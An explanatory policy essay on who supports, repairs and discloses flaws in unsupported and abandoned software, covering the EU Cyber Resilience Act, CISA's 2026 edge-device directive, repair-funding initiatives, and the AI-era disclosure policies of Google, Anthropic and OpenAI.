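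Household devices will normally have to install security updates automatically, so a router's owner would no longer need to do it manually. Industrial equipment is exempt because an automatic update could interrupt a machine such as a pump. A maker may stop fixing an old version of its software only if users can move to the newest one for free, without paying to change their other hardware or software.

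The maker is also responsible for components it did not write. If a router contains a library whose author has left, the router's maker has to fix the library's flaws in its own product. It must also send the fix to the library's maintainer, which achieves nothing if there no longer is one. Ten makers could therefore each fix the same abandoned library without knowing about the others, while the public copy keeps its flaws.

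The largest gap is the equipment people already own. Products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 stay outside the support rules unless somebody substantially modifies them later. A controller sold in November 2027 could run until 2050 without the rules ever requiring its maker to fix it. Newer equipment can outlive its support too. The Act's introduction says that industrial control systems often stay in use for far longer than five years and should get longer support, but it gives no figure. If a maker chooses ten years and a waterworks keeps the controller for 25, the waterworks goes without the maker's support for the last 15.

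A maker that is going out of business has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it closes. Importers and shops that learn of the closure have to pass the news on. They don't have to supply fixes unless they sold the product under their own brand, in which case the law treats them as the maker.

Supporting a product for years after its last sale is expensive, and some small makers may leave the market instead. Negotiators tried to address this by giving makers three years to prepare and adding help for small firms, according to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. Owners, however, worry that makers will choose the shortest support period they can defend. Market authorities will publish the average period for each kind of product, and the European Commission can set a higher minimum where the periods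 look inadequate. The Commission needs those data before it can act, so the earliest products may get little more than five years of support.

#### Warnings about old products

The Act's reporting rules already cover products that people bought years ago. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send them a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround. It must also tell the affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

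The text does not tie these duties to the support period, so a company that stopped supporting a router in 2019 still has to tell its owners if it learns in 2026 that attackers are breaking into it. It doesn't have to repair the router. If the company doesn't tell the owners in time, the response team can. But the duty begins only when attackers use a flaw, so an AI company's discovery of one doesn't trigger it. Also, few router makers know who owns their routers.

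#### Volunteers and foundations

People who give their software away and earn nothing from it have no duties under the Act. The Act places a few duties on "open-source software stewards", which are foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects over the long term. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but the authorities cannot fine them.

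This leaves much important code with nobody legally responsible for it. The case for the exemption is that legal duties would drive out unpaid maintainers, some of whom, like Wellnhofer at libxml2, have already quit over security reports. The Act instead puts the duty on companies that sell products containing the code. This is sensible for a library inside a commercial router, but a free calendar add-on that clubs install directly has no such company behind it.

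### Opening abandoned code

Dan Geer, then head of security at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, proposed a stricter rule at the 2014 Black Hat conference. Under his rule, a company that stopped supporting a program would have to release its source code so that others could repair it. He compared abandoned software with abandoned cars and bank accounts, which the law eventually lets somebody else take over.

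The Cyber Resilience Act only invites makers to consider releasing their code when support ends. Its introduction suggests publishing it or passing it to a company that promises to keep fixing flaws, under a contract that keeps the code confidential.

Makers have reasonable objections to a compulsory version. Old code often contains parts that the maker licensed from someone else and has no right to publish. Newer products may also share much of it, so publishing the code of an old router could reveal flaws in the current one. Transferring the code confidentially to one repair company would largely solve the second problem. AI has weakened the case for secrecy, since Forescout's test showed that searching compiled software for flaws is now cheap too. Attackers can therefore learn much of what they would learn from the source code, while an honest repairer who rebuilds it has to worry about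 copyright.

Source code alone is not enough to fix a device that accepts only software signed with the maker's key, and a bankrupt company may have nobody left to hand over the code or the key. When a product goes on sale, its maker could deposit both with a third party, who would release them when support ends. The key would need more protection than the code, because anyone who held it could send malicious updates to every device. It should probably go only to a vetted repairer, which brings back the problem XZ Utils had in deciding whether to trust a stranger.

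Lawmakers have had more success with the smaller demand that makers state how long support will last. Britain has required this for connected consumer products since April 2024. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages of 184 such products in 2024 and found that 163 did not give this information. A model bill that Consumer Reports and other groups published in 2025 would require makers to give customers a support end date at purchase and notify them when support ends. It would also make internet providers replace routers they have supplied once support for them ends.

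Printing an end-of-support date on the box costs the maker almost nothing and lets an operator with two hundred devices plan their replacement, but it doesn't repair anything and many buyers will ignore it. The router clause would probably protect more homes, because the provider knows where each of its routers is and can post a new one even to households that have never heard of end-of-life dates.

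### Owners

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued in February 2026, makes federal agencies, but not other owners, responsible for replacing unsupported edge devices such as routers and firewalls. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the timetable. Agencies had to install available patches immediately unless doing so would break something essential. They had three months to check their networks for devices on CISA's list of unsupported equipment. They must replace devices already past support within a year and any others they identify within 18 months. The last deadline falls after 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

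Agencies had to complete the immediate patching and the inventory in 2026. They do not have to remove any devices until February 2027, and that deadline will be the first test of whether they replace old equipment.

The directive also covers network hardware that contractors manage for an agency and services they host for it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*. It does not apply to states, towns, companies or households. Instead, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and others published a fact sheet with advice for them. It warns that hackers working for governments use unsupported edge devices to enter networks and stay there.

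Earlier orders responded to particular attacks. In 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03 Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* required agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls while intruders were exploiting two flaws in that product line. Under the 2026 directive, agencies must replace a firewall because its support has ended, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. This makes the contain-or-replace view a rule that applies regardless of what AI discovers.

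A year is a long time to leave a known target in place when, as with PHP, attacks can begin within days. But agencies need some of that time to buy and test replacements, and a much shorter deadline would push them to cut connections that people depend on. They can restrict access to the old devices until the replacements are ready.

Extending the rule to a town's waterworks would be harder. CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, and if a state ordered towns to replace their old controllers without paying for it, many would probably miss the deadline. Such a rule would need to come with grants and allow for equipment that can be replaced only during a planned shutdown.

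### Who pays for repairs

At least five industry initiatives to repair open-source software faster appeared between May and July 2026, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat put $5 billion behind one of them, Lightwell. The others came from Chainguard, the Linux Foundation, a financial-industry group and Nvidia. Some of the demand comes from large users of open-source code. Chainguard's head of security told Poireault that banks had used AI to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

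Lightwell is meant to protect the package versions that Red Hat's business customers run. This is promising for old and abandoned software because it starts from what people use rather than who maintains it. If enough customers depend on a package whose author disappeared years ago, Red Hat has a reason to repair it, even if nobody from the project applies for help or replies. It has no such reason to repair a package used only by clubs and small shops. Paid repair can also leave everyone else exposed if the seller keeps the patch private, although without paying customers there might be no patch at all.

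AI companies have given much more for finding flaws than for repairing them. When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, it promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can also be used to write patches, but they don't give maintainers an income. If Anthropic had divided the $4 million among the 680 projects that received its reports by November, each would have got about $5,900.

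Anthropic offers other free help, but people have to apply for it. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) invites maintainers of critical projects to apply for OSS Scanner, and eligible maintainers and contributors to apply for six months of a Claude subscription. When a program's author has left, nobody is there to apply.

Public money is much scarcer. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software that companies and public services depend on, had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects by early 2025, about 0.5% of the sum behind Lightwell. But it can choose projects for their importance, whether or not they have customers. It paid for the 2024 audit of PHP that found the first sign of the PHP2Shell problem. PHP's small staff then took two years to fix it, which suggests that whoever funds a search for vulnerabilities should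 also set aside money for the fixes.

Public funds like this one subsidise rich companies that use the code for free, and some taxpayers will object to that. But the same repairs also protect town halls and clubs, and no single company gains enough to pay for them alone.

A public fund could go further and hire programmers to repair abandoned libraries. By the earlier estimate, it would need few people to review the patches. It would also need registries such as npm to agree to publish the repaired versions, and that agreement would be harder to get than the money.

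In July 2026 the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It may suit unmaintained software, because the White House said it would "receive and patch" flaws, which wouldn't require a maintainer to apply for help. But the White House also said Gold Eagle would use existing resources, so the people writing and releasing the patches would have to come from agencies that already have other work.

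### Reports that nobody answers

Finders of flaws have no general duty to repair them, but they decide what becomes public. Google's Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Its old *90+30 policy* gave makers an extra 30 days for users to install a fix, and a maker that was nearly finished with a fix could ask for 14 days' grace. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaces this with a fixed deadline of 90 days after the report, when Google will publish whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

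Silvanovich gives two main reasons. Attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for another month protects few people. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. Exceptions remain, for example for flaws that attackers are already using and, rarely, for hardware.

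Makers told Google that abruptly shortening the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that they would have to handle Google's reports before more serious ones, and that makers who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. Google therefore shortened the deadline gradually. This approach depends on makers being able to fix flaws faster. Project Zero mostly studies products from large companies, so it will seldom have to decide what to do when no company is left to fix a flaw.

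Anthropic faces that decision far more often, with 1,452 of its reports unanswered in November. Under its shorter deadlines, an outside coordinator called in after 15 days of silence will have 15 more days to find somebody responsible for a serious flaw, down from 60, and 30 days for a less serious one. Anthropic can give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days, but an absent maintainer cannot request this extension.

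Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines either. In June VulnCheck noted that another 168 findings were about to reach the 90-day limit and wondered whether the company would follow through. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some reports of high and critical severity were overdue for publication. It is giving the maintainers 30 more days and will start publishing the reports in January. Some will presumably concern abandoned projects. If Anthropic marks which vulnerabilities have no fix, researchers could check whether attacks using them increase after publication. That would be some of the first direct evidence on whether publishing unfixed vulnerabilities does harm.

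OpenAI has the opposite default. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it usually publishes only after the maintainer explicitly agrees. If nobody is there to agree, the flaw will probably stay secret. So the owner of the same abandoned add-on might get a warning if Anthropic found the flaw but not if OpenAI did.

#### Publish, tell a few, or wait

The case for publishing flaws has grown stronger as more people search with the same tools. Anthropic reports that others are rediscovering flaws more often. In May Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, complained that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The objection is that publication still helps attackers who hadn't found the flaw, and no patch will come to offset that.

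A finder can reduce this harm by publishing less. When Anthropic reveals a finding in its ledger, it publishes a file that contains the steps for reproducing the flaw (Anthropic, 2026). A shopkeeper deciding whether to delete an add-on would need only the product's name, the affected versions and the kind of damage. An operator would also need to know which connections to block. Project Zero's early notices to downstream makers give even less detail, and Willis announced that Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-hunting project, would try them too. Short notices offer limited protection, since Madhavapeddy's agent found working flaws from a rough description, but attackers would at least still have to do that work.

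Telling only the people who can act suits industrial equipment better. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone may report a flaw confidentially to a national response team or ENISA, and the reporting platform must share information about flaws that have no fix or workaround only with those who need it. A response team could warn waterworks that run a discontinued controller without naming the controller in public.

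A government might keep the flaw for spying, or details might leak, as they did when close to 100 organisations had advance notice of the PHP flaws. Both risks grow with time, so the finder could set a date for a public warning when handing over the report. The method also fails for products whose owners nobody can list, such as the calendar add-on, because no agency knows which clubs use it.

Publishing nothing about a vulnerability can make sense for a few weeks while someone arranges protection. An add-on directory, for example, could withdraw an abandoned add-on and warn the sites that use it before the finder publishes anything. Longer silence is hard to defend, because owners can't isolate or replace a machine they don't know is dangerous. Current disclosure policies mostly cover contacting the maintainer. When software has no maintainer, the finder should probably first contact the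 directory, internet provider or response team that can still reach its users.
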